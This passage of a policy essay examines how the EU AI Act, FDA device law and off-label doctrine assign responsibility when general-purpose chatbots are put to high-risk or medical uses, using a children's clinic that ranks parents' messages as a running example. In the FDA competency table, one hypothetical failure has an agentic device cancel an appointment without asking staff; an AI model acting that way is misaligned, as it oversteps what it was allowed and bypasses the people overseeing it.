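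A chatbot that excludes hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses would still serve many purposes. But a company could no longer sell a chatbot for everything without either excluding the high-risk uses or meeting the rules for them. BSA's July reply includes a proposal that would allow this again if the provider clearly presented the system as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Nearly every chatbot maker could truthfully present its product that way at launch.

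BSA's point about control is stronger. Providers often can't see what a business customer does with a general tool, so BSA would place the duties on the customer who chooses the high-risk use. DLA Piper goes further and treats the user of a multi-purpose system as the one who defines its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the use the provider intends. The firm itself describes paragraph 12 as in effect creating a presumption against providers of broadly marketed systems.

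The draft should also trouble people who distrust disclaimers, because paragraph 12 lets a company escape the high-risk class without changing its product. The company only has to repeat its exclusion in every document and remove the recruiter from its website. This is better than a single clause in the terms, since the company gives up the sales that such advertising would have brought.

### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

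Some critics in the United States focus on the product itself. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published in May 2026 by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health already falls under medical device law despite OpenAI's disclaimer.

Martin and Peile start from the statutory definition. One function intended for diagnosis or prevention can be enough to give FDA authority, even if the others only promote a healthy lifestyle, and the product's design can be evidence of intent. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and expense of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile argue that if the product has no guardrails against this, their absence is an intentional feature of its design. They conclude that the intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms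 and that FDA should act.

They also worry about why people would believe the answers. A chatbot with access to someone's records gives an answer that seems to be about that person, unlike a medical website, which gives every reader the same page. But the answer still depends on how accurately the user describes the symptoms. False reassurance is most tempting to people who have the most trouble paying for an appointment.

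Stephen Gilbert and colleagues put this conclusion in the title of a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine*, "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices", well before OpenAI offered a chatbot that reads medical records. Their title refers to such chatbots in general. Martin and Peile's case is easier to make because it concerns one product with "Health" in its name.

Martin and Peile do not discuss an obvious objection, the federal rule's proviso on mere knowledge. The proviso does not defeat their argument, because it does not cover an unauthorised chatbot for patients, but the thinking behind it exposes a weakness in their reasoning about guardrails. OpenAI knows that people ask for diagnoses and, according to Martin and Peile, has not stopped them. If that failure counts as design, then knowing about a use and not blocking it is enough to prove an intention. The proviso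 would then protect hardly anyone, because the maker of an authorised device could nearly always have added some obstacle to the off-label use it knows about. The same reasoning would also apply to ordinary goods such as a magnifying-glass app, which has no filter to stop people examining a mole and which FDA does not regulate.

The argument is also conditional, since Martin and Peile write "if ChatGPT Health lacks guardrails" but did not test whether it has them. They point out that the advertising mentions no safeguards against misuse, but this doesn't show how the product responds to someone describing a cough. Their title is firmer than their text, where they describe the product as "likely implicated" as a device.

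A better version of the argument would rely on features OpenAI built into the product, such as the connection to medical records and the alerts about new health trends. OpenAI added these deliberately, and FDA could cite them as evidence from "design or composition" without mentioning a missing guardrail. OpenAI could answer that it built them to help people understand a result or prepare for an appointment, and that neither is diagnosis. US courts have mostly judged intended use by promotional claims, so it is uncertain which side would win. The outcome would depend largely on whether explaining a person's test result counts as a medical act.

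### What the chatbot tells the patient

MHRA put a similar question to regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives at a workshop on 5 February 2026, as part of its AI Airlock programme for testing how device rules apply to AI. The workshop report is expressly not MHRA policy, and some of what the delegates wanted goes beyond current UK law, under which the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material determine a product's medical purpose.

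Delegates discussed two real products. Numan, a digital healthcare company, offers an AI health coach called Nu, which it positions as a wellness tool. It planned to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary of device law once it used or interpreted a person's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it could. They considered the use of personal data the key factor. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT Health would be close to that boundary because it explains results using a user's records.

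TORTUS makes a tool that listens to consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. The company has declared it a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class. The tool would probably belong in a higher class if it moved from documenting consultations to supporting diagnosis, but delegates found it hard to say when that happens. They also described a "reliance bias paradox": the more accurate the tool proves, the less carefully doctors may check its notes. Its influence on care could therefore grow without any change in its declared purpose or its output, so examining the output alone would not reveal the change.

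Delegates attached a lot of weight to phrasing. They did not think that "You may have this disease" suggested a medical device, because it leaves the decision to the user, but "You have this disease", stated as new information, probably would. In the second case, they felt that the product's actual function and risks should determine whether it is a medical device, and that a stated intention or a simple disclaimer was not enough.

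This is the clearest statement of the output test in the debate, but a company could instruct its model to write "may" and change nothing else, and a frightened parent might act on either sentence. The distinction is also hard to square with the report's own summary of existing concepts. For a device that lay people use, an indicative diagnosis may already be enough to count as allowing direct diagnosis, which affects the risk class. "You may have this disease" sounds like an indicative diagnosis. The delegates could not say whether telling someone they are anaemic differs in law from telling them they have low iron.

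A language model may also use "may" in one reply and "have" in the next. No regulator could let a product's status as a device change with each answer. An output test therefore needs a way to decide how many answers to sample and what share of them matters, but the workshop did not offer one.

Delegates were more willing to say what manufacturers should build. They suggested restricting a tool to set uses, switching off diagnostic output in non-clinical products, and advising users to seek professional help when they enter something alarming. They also warned against names such as "Clinical Companion" for tools that are not clinical. They recognised that strong guardrails may drive users to general-purpose models that have none, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would close the gap, but it would also reduce access, which worries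 supporters of the declaration view. The report gives no estimate of how many people this would affect or how well the regulated tools would serve them.

For products just outside device law, delegates proposed a voluntary "Disqualification Statement" in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it keeps the product's functions from expanding. MHRA could not enforce the statement because the product would not be a device, so the statement would amount to a longer, more informative disclaimer.

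### Back at the children's clinic

For the clinic that ranks parents' messages with a general chatbot, the result depends on which evidence counts.

Under paragraph 12, the company's marketing would matter most once the EU's high-risk rules apply. If the company sells the chatbot for every task in every workplace and excludes nothing, the chatbot is high-risk from the day of sale, because its purpose covers the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage. The company would then have to manage risks, test the chatbot and provide for human oversight before the clinic subscribed, whether or not this clinic's inbox counts as an emergency service. If the company has excluded triage and the other listed uses in all its materials, the clinic's use is foreseeable misuse, and the chatbot is not high-risk.

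The chatbot's design is weak evidence of a medical purpose. Nobody built it to triage sick children, and it has no connection to medical records. To classify it as a device on design alone, a US regulator would have to rely on the missing guardrail, which is the weakest part of the Petrie-Flom argument. A sales page showing a paediatric receptionist would be far better evidence.

The output is the strongest evidence that the chatbot is doing medical work. When asked to rank the messages, it lists one child first and puts the newborn with a fever near the bottom, without qualifying the ranking with words like "may". By the MHRA delegates' standard, a product that makes definite statements about which patient can wait is doing medical work, whatever its maker intended. But the company would learn this only by testing the chatbot on such messages, and paragraph 12 doesn't require a company to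 do that if it has excluded triage in every document.

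## The view that whoever changes the use should answer for it

Suppose a van maker tests its vans for carrying parcels, and a garage buys one, bolts in twelve seats and sells it as a school minibus. Only the garage knows that children will be sitting in the back, so it should test the seats and belts. Supporters of this view would treat a company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring or triage tool in the same way.

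Under this view, the party that changes a product's use takes on the maker's duties, including testing, as well as the blame. The declaration view also leaves a new use at the user's risk, but nobody has to test the product for it.

The main argument for this view is that whoever changes the use knows more about it than the maker does. The maker of a general chatbot often can't see what a business customer does with it, as BSA told the European Commission. A hospital that uses the chatbot knows which patients it treats, who reads the answers and what happens if an answer is wrong. It can stop the use the same day or limit it to adults, whereas the maker might have to change the product for everyone. The hospital also gains from the new use, so if it has to pay for the testing, it has a reason to ask whether the gain is worth the cost.

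### Off-label use in medicine

Medicine has long worked partly on this principle. US device law (21 U.S.C. 396) does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. FDA decides which devices a company may sell and for which uses, while the states license and discipline doctors.

Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives the example of a stent that FDA approved for opening narrowed arteries in the brain after repeated strokes. A doctor may implant it in a patient who doesn't have that condition without new FDA approval, as long as the doctor is practising medicine and has not altered the device. Such off-label use can hurt patients. In 2019 FDA reminded doctors that a study had found a higher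 risk of stroke or death when they used the stent outside its approved uses.

The maker has less freedom. Section 396 leaves the existing limits on promotion in place, and FDA treats promotion of an off-label use as evidence of misbranding, which is an offence. Davis notes that the statute doesn't expressly ban such promotion and that FDA lets companies give hospitals and insurers some truthful information beyond the labelling. But a maker can't simply advertise the off-label use, so the doctor needs better grounds for it than the maker's advertising.

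A doctor who uses a product off-label must be well informed about it and base the decision on sound scientific reasoning and evidence. A patient who is harmed can sue the doctor for malpractice. The maker also keeps some responsibility. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers.

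### Whether the same conditions hold for a chatbot

Off-label use works tolerably well because the doctor has relevant training, can usually find some evidence about the new use, and owes the patient a duty that a court or licensing board can enforce.

Davis doubts that doctors' training is enough even for authorised AI devices. A surgeon who knows arteries can reason about how a stent will behave in a narrower one. But if software was trained on adults' scans, a doctor can't easily predict how it will perform on a child's, because nobody can see how it reaches its results. The training data may also underrepresent some groups of patients. Davis concludes that doctors may be unable to make a fully informed decision, and calls for binding federal rules, state regulation and private regulation in place of the FDA's non-binding guidance.

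The lack of evidence seems a bigger problem than the software's opacity. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Doctors could use opaque software on children with similar confidence if someone had tested it on enough children.

A hospital that adapts a chatbot to sort referral letters by urgency meets some of these conditions. It owes its patients a duty of care, and they can sue it. Its doctors can judge whether a referral is urgent, so they can spot a bad ranking if they read the letters themselves, though few will know which mistakes the chatbot tends to make. At first the hospital has no evidence of how well the chatbot ranks, because nobody has studied this chatbot, with these instructions, on these letters. The hospital could compare the chatbot's rankings with its own doctors' decisions, but it would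 have to repeat the comparison whenever the maker changed the model. Section 396 doesn't help the hospital, because it protects the use of legally marketed devices, and a general chatbot is not one.

Small hospitals would find the testing hardest. The American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to address the lack of infrastructure and resources, particularly in rural and safety-net hospitals, according to 24x7, a medical equipment trade magazine.

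The comparison with medicine does not fit a parent who asks a chatbot whether a child's fever can wait until morning. The parent knows the child better than any company does, but is not trained to recognise a wrong answer and has no evidence about how often the chatbot gives one. Making the parent answer for the use adds little, because the parent and the child already bear the consequences.

### How the AI Act transfers the provider's duties

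The AI Act applies the same principle to businesses and public bodies. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations, if it does any of the following:

- Article 25(1)(a): it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the obligations differently.
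- Article 25(1)(b): it makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- Article 25(1)(c): it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

EU medical device law already has a similar rule. Under Article 16 of the 2017 regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

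CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how Article 25 might work in practice. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. Article 25(1)(c) can apply without any technical change. The table gives some of CERRE's examples.

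| What happens | Does the party become a provider? |
|---|---|
| A retailer has a high-risk system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. It starts using the system to assess staff for promotion, feeds in attendance data and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably, under Article 25(1)(b) |
| A company builds a tool on a general-purpose chatbot that takes a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist | Yes, under Article 25(1)(c) |
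| A company gives all its staff the same chatbot. The personnel department ranks applicants by hand but uses the chatbot to summarise and compare their CVs | Unclear |
| University teachers use it to write exam questions and sample answers, then mark the exams by hand | Unclear |
| The chatbot gains the ability to plan and use other software, and starts contributing to a high-risk purpose that nobody chose for it | Unclear, because Article 25(1)(c) assumes that somebody made the choice |

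A provider can influence how often its customers become responsible for a changed use. The more foreseeable changes it covers in its initial assessment, the fewer customers have to do a new assessment themselves.

The rules on modification and purpose may not cover some of the changes of use that worry supporters of this view. Suppose a provider assesses a high-risk triage system for adults, and a hospital uses it unaltered on children. Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply, because the system is already high-risk. Article 25(1)(b) may not apply either, because the definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the system.

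The Commission's AI Office has promised guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. It had not yet issued them in June 2026, when CERRE published its paper and asked for criteria and lists of changes that would and would not qualify.

### The first provider's duty to help

Once a third party takes over as provider of a specific system, the original provider no longer has that role, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete. In the European Commission's current text, it includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. A hospital that wanted to use a chatbot on children's cases could then learn that the maker had tested it only on adults.

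The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Read literally, the exception covers the whole paragraph, including the rule that releases the original provider, but its closing words refer only to cooperation and documents.

Makers of general-purpose chatbots have a strong reason to use this exception. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, they already need to exclude high-risk uses consistently to keep their products out of the high-risk class. They can add a ban on high-risk changes to the same clause. A customer who makes such a change anyway may then have all the provider's duties but no right to the information needed to fulfil them.

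Supporters of the view can defend this result by arguing that a company that has forbidden a change shouldn't have to help a customer make it, and that a customer who can't get the documentation can choose another product. This is fair to a firm that deliberately builds a hiring tool and has lawyers to read the terms, but less fair to a hospital that discovers its staff have been using a chatbot this way for six months, even though the hospital can then stop them.

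Article 25(4) may offer another route to the information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the AI systems or models in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exception in Article 25(2) doesn't apply to Article 25(4), but a customer probably couldn't use Article 25(4) to force an agreement on a company that has prohibited the use.

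### Deployers and people at home

An organisation that uses a high-risk system without becoming its provider has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough. It must also monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and generally keep the logs for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the organisation must tell them.

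Article 26's duty to follow the instructions has no general exception for professional judgement. Under US off-label doctrine, by contrast, a doctor may depart from a device's labelling for a good medical reason.

The duties in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems. An organisation that uses a general chatbot outside the high-risk class has none of them until it changes the chatbot's purpose enough to become a provider, and then it must meet all of a provider's obligations. The Act has no intermediate level for an organisation that has started doing something risky with a general tool but has not built a product. Article 26 would suit such an organisation better, since arranging oversight and informing the people affected would be much easier for it than carrying out a conformity assessment.

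People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties. A parent who asks a chatbot about a fever doesn't have to follow instructions or keep logs, and requiring this would be absurd. But if the maker has kept the chatbot out of the high-risk class, nobody has to meet the high-risk rules for that conversation. Making the person who changes the use responsible offers no good way to fill this gap.

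### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Article 25 covers AI systems. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI set a separate threshold for the underlying models. As a rough criterion, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold in the rules, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and about 3.3 × 10²² for others. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

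Few hospitals would come close to the threshold. A developer that trained a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold would be a third of that, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴. A hospital that trained the model further on 100 million tokens of its own letters would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

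The hospital therefore wouldn't become the model's provider, though it could become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the result for triage. The threshold gives this view little support because it measures how much work went into a modification, not its purpose, and a clinic can change a chatbot's use completely without touching the model.

### Becoming a provider by accident

Many organisations could take on a provider's duties without noticing. The personnel department in CERRE's example might first use AI to summarise CVs, then to compare two applicants, and later to suggest who should get an interview, without any manager having decided to build a hiring system. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

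It would be better to count a change of purpose as the organisation's when the organisation has adopted it, for example in a written procedure or a tool built for the task, or when it is a regular practice that managers knew about or should have noticed. A single prompt from one employee would not be enough. Counting only formally adopted uses would reward managers who avoid asking what their staff do, much as a rule based on a maker's knowledge rewards makers who never check how their products are used.

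Downstream companies also lack information about the models they use. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, points out that companies building on someone else's model may know little about its training, evaluation, limitations and updates. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the model's developer may also change it after the device is in use, while the device company remains responsible for showing that the device is safe.

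If an update causes problems without anyone changing the use, a rule that holds whoever changed the use responsible would apply to nobody. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The provider of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Both systems are still used as before, but the monitoring system now receives scores that its own provider never tested it with, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

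These examples limit the view without defeating it. A company can fairly answer for its choice of a new use and for what it could have found out about that use, but not for a model update that nobody told it about.

### Doctors against developers

The question of who should answer came up again when FDA asked for comments on its discussion paper and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also called for manufacturers to be held accountable, according to *ATA Action Responds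 to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

Doctors have worried for some time about being held liable when AI causes harm. In May 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), criticised a new federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Law360 reported him as saying that if an algorithm leads to discrimination against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". In 2025 the AMA asked the government to limit doctors' liability for AI errors. In an earlier FDA consultation, hospitals and medical groups argued that manufacturers should monitor AI devices after sale, according to MedTech Dive.

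The October dispute is about medical devices, whose makers have usually declared a medical use. A hospital that uses such a device as labelled has not changed the use, so a supporter of this view can agree with the healthcare groups that the maker should answer for it. The two sides disagree only when a hospital does not follow the labelling or turns a general chatbot into a medical tool.

The healthcare groups still have a point, because the maker can measure how often its model overlooks a patient's age, and few hospitals can. But the maker doesn't know that nurses at one clinic leave the bottom half of the list until after lunch. Each side can evaluate only part of the risk, which is a reason to divide the duties between them.

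The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written for businesses including device makers, model developers and healthcare systems, points towards such a division. The Chamber wants FDA to assess risk along the whole path from a device's output to a clinical decision, including the qualifications of anyone who reviews the output. If a maker's labelling says that a paediatric nurse should review each answer, the hospital has to provide that nurse.

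### Ranking the clinic's messages

The children's clinic is responsible under both this view and the declaration view, but this view would also require it to test the chatbot for use in ranking parents' messages. American off-label doctrine covers neither the clinic nor the hospital with its referral letters. The clinic would have to rely on the ordinary rules of medical practice, and it would struggle to show evidence for the new use.

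In the EU, the clinic's duties would depend on documents that it didn't write. Suppose an authority decides, once the high-risk rules apply, that ranking the messages is emergency triage. If the company has consistently excluded triage and forbidden high-risk changes, the clinic becomes the provider and the company owes it no help. If the company has advertised the chatbot for everything and excluded nothing, the chatbot may already be high-risk under paragraph 12. In that case, Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply, and the clinic has only a deployer's duties, including telling parents about the chatbot. The clinic would therefore be better off buying from the less careful company. If the ranking doesn't count as emergency triage or make the chatbot a medical device, neither party has high-risk duties.

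The clinic could test the chatbot on old messages and compare its ranking with a nurse's, but the sample might not include the most serious cases. If one message in a thousand concerns a dangerously ill newborn, a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing no such message, so the chatbot could get a perfect score without being tested on one. A company that pooled 200 messages from each of a hundred clinics could expect about twenty such messages.

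The clinic can also compare the chatbot with the care that patients would realistically receive without it. Pennic reports that ATA Action wants FDA to make this comparison for AI devices. At this clinic, a nurse might have read the messages in the order they arrived, and the newborn's parents might also have waited until the afternoon. The clinic would have a good defence if the ranking usually got the sickest children seen sooner, but it would need to have checked whether this was true for newborns.

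## The view that general-purpose models should be judged by capability, not purpose

Supporters of this view would regulate general-purpose models with tests and duties that depend on what a model can do, whatever its maker says it is for. Driving tests work in a similar way. An examiner checks whether applicants can drive, not where they plan to go, and the state sets stricter tests for people who want to drive a lorry.

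Claire Boine and David Rolnick's *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023) compares regulating these systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Kim (2026) addresses the same problem in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. A rule based on purpose works only if someone decides a product's purpose before it reaches users, and nobody does this for a general chatbot. The maker's stated purpose is too broad to test, the use that goes wrong may never appear in the marketing, and the clinic or parent who chooses that use is poorly placed to study the model.

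A model's abilities and weaknesses exist before anyone chooses a use for it. If a model tends to overlook a patient's age, that weakness could affect a clinic that ranks messages, a parent who asks about a dose and a school nurse who summarises a medical form. A regulator that judged models by purpose would have to find the weakness separately in each product, if its rules covered those products. The model's developer could find it once, before release, and correct it for everyone.

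This argument depends on how well results on one task predict performance on another. A model that asks for a child's age in conversation may still ignore it when ranking forty messages at once. If such gaps are common, a regulator has to find out how the model will be used and test each use.

### The AI Act's duties for models

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These duties attach to the model, so a provider can't escape them by disclaiming a use. Under Article 53, the provider must:

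- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for the authorities to request
- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

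Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the provider used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model, regardless of the model's purpose. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls below the threshold, but the same model trained on 24 trillion tokens would be just above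 it.

Purpose still plays some part in these rules. Providers must document the tasks they intend the model to perform and the kinds of system that can include it. These duties also don't replace the high-risk rules, so a hiring tool built on the model is still classified by its purpose.

Carey (2025) criticises this approach for turning uncertainty into a legal category. The criticism has some force because the definitions tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and identify those capabilities by comparison with the leading models. A provider can therefore learn that its model is classed as posing systemic risk without learning what harm it is likely to cause. The amount of computation used in training is also a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

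Legislators can reply that most of the extra duties consist of finding out what the model might do. Requiring an evaluation is reasonable when nobody knows how dangerous a product is, but a ban is much harder to justify on those grounds. Carey's criticism is more troubling for a provider that wants to know when it has evaluated enough, because some uncertainty about a model always remains.

### Dangerous ability and missing ability

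Duties that increase with a model's capability suit harms that take a lot of capability to cause. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models singles out four risks for providers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Most of the danger in an undeclared medical use comes from too little capability rather than too much. A chatbot puts a feverish newborn near the bottom of a queue of messages because it isn't good enough at medicine. A smaller, cheaper model would probably rank the messages worse, yet its provider would have fewer duties under the AI Act. To protect the newborn by looking at capability, regulators need to set a minimum competence that a product must reach before people rely on it.

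### Licensing clinical AI as states license doctors

Medical licensing already sets a minimum of this kind for people. Two 2026 articles propose using it as a model for regulating clinical AI, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* and the other by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's description of two recent papers that make this argument. They argue that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules to work. They would replace those rules with a system based on medical training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Under such a system, an AI product would pass an examination, work for a time under clinicians who check its answers, and be retested periodically.

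The medical licence is an appealing model for judging general-purpose AI because it doesn't depend on a list of purposes. Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient the doctor will see, so they test a sample of cases and trust that the results are some guide to the rest.

That trust depends on what examiners know about people. A young doctor who calculates an infant's dose correctly has also spent years around patients and will notice when a baby is struggling to breathe. A model can pass the same written exam with none of that experience, and it may fail at something no examiner would think to check. The proposals need evidence that exam results predict how well a model performs in clinics.

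A doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, but a licensed model could repeat one mistake in every clinic that uses it. The developer can also replace the model overnight, so a yearly test would come too late and the model would need re-evaluation after each significant update.

### FDA's grid for judging risk

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, adapts the licensing idea to device law. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Guidance could take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance came years later.

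FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis shows how independently the function acts. It runs from non-directive information (such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event) through directive information (such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care) and clinician-supervised actions to fully autonomous actions.

The other axis shows how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although both functions only provide information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed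 strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Several details would matter a great deal for chatbots:

- Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive if it otherwise tells the patient what to do.
- A conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, so FDA would look at realistic conversations as a whole.
- Functions for patients may rank higher on the consequences axis, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.
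- Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a failure, as does sending too few people.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA may rank functions that measure things or process signals higher, even if they don't direct anything, because users often can't check the result themselves.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to an existing standard for managing medical device risks, ISO 14971, which covers both the probability and the severity of harm. As a function becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch its mistakes, so harm becomes more likely.

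### Testing for competence

Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but this may not be practical for a generative product. FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" assessment that would begin with large numbers of standardised tests outside patient care (benchmarking). The table lists the ten elements FDA suggests and, for each, a hypothetical failure in a device that handles parents' messages to a children's clinic.

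| Element | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating them | The device reassures the parents of a newborn with a fever |
| Staying within scope | After a long exchange about a rash, it starts to advise on the mother's medication |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | It states outdated advice with full confidence |
| Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | It suggests a medicine that is unsafe for infants |
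| Gathering and analysing information | It ranks a message without asking for the child's age |
| Calculation and measurement | It reads a weight in pounds as kilograms and doubles the dose |
| Communication and comprehension | It words an instruction so that a tired parent misreads it |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | It changes the ranking when the same messages arrive in a different order |
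| Performance across subgroups | It underrates symptoms that parents describe in a dialect |
| Agentic competencies, for devices that carry out tasks in several steps | It cancels an appointment without asking a member of staff |

FDA would choose the elements for each device based on its intended use and risk. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. FDA would apply the same condition to a language model that grades them.

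Good benchmark scores may not show how a device performs in a busy clinic, so FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. A maker could use one of five approaches, which become more rigorous and expose patients more directly:

1. It tests the device on records of real patients' inputs.
2. It runs the device alongside ordinary care but hides the output from staff, which FDA calls shadow deployment.
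3. Trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. Clinicians judge the device's output in real cases.
5. The maker runs a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. When a question has no single right answer, the agency might compare the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. FDA asked the public how many cases a maker would need.

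Lenz finds these methods reasonable but familiar, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also points out that FDA doesn't explain how to write design requirements for a product with such varied output, although the pass mark in any test has to come from those requirements. For most devices, the requirements come from the intended use, which a general-purpose product lacks.

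### Watching the device after release

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check whether performance declines as patients or the underlying model change. A maker could have some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it intends to modify the device.

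Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells services in this area and has lobbied for the idea since 2024, but its argument is sound for a product that changes often.

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected a patient. That may be acceptable for advice on poison ivy, but it is much harder to accept for a newborn with a fever. FDA could use its own grid to accept monitoring in place of some evidence before sale only for the less serious functions. Lenz doubts that the agency will do this at all. FDA has already said in guidance that data collected after sale can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this.

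### The voluntary file on the model

FDA suggests that model developers could submit a confidential "Foundation Model Device Master File" to help other companies build medical devices on their models. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients and any commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer FDA to the file in their own applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

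The EU requires model providers to give similar information to the companies that build on their models. FDA's file would be voluntary, and the device maker might never see its contents. FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that sells its model mainly for office work would gain little from describing how the model fails in hospitals.

### What the comments asked for

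The paper drew more than 500 comments offering widely varying advice, according to RAPS. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. In one group of comments, organisations representing providers said that developers should be accountable for these devices.

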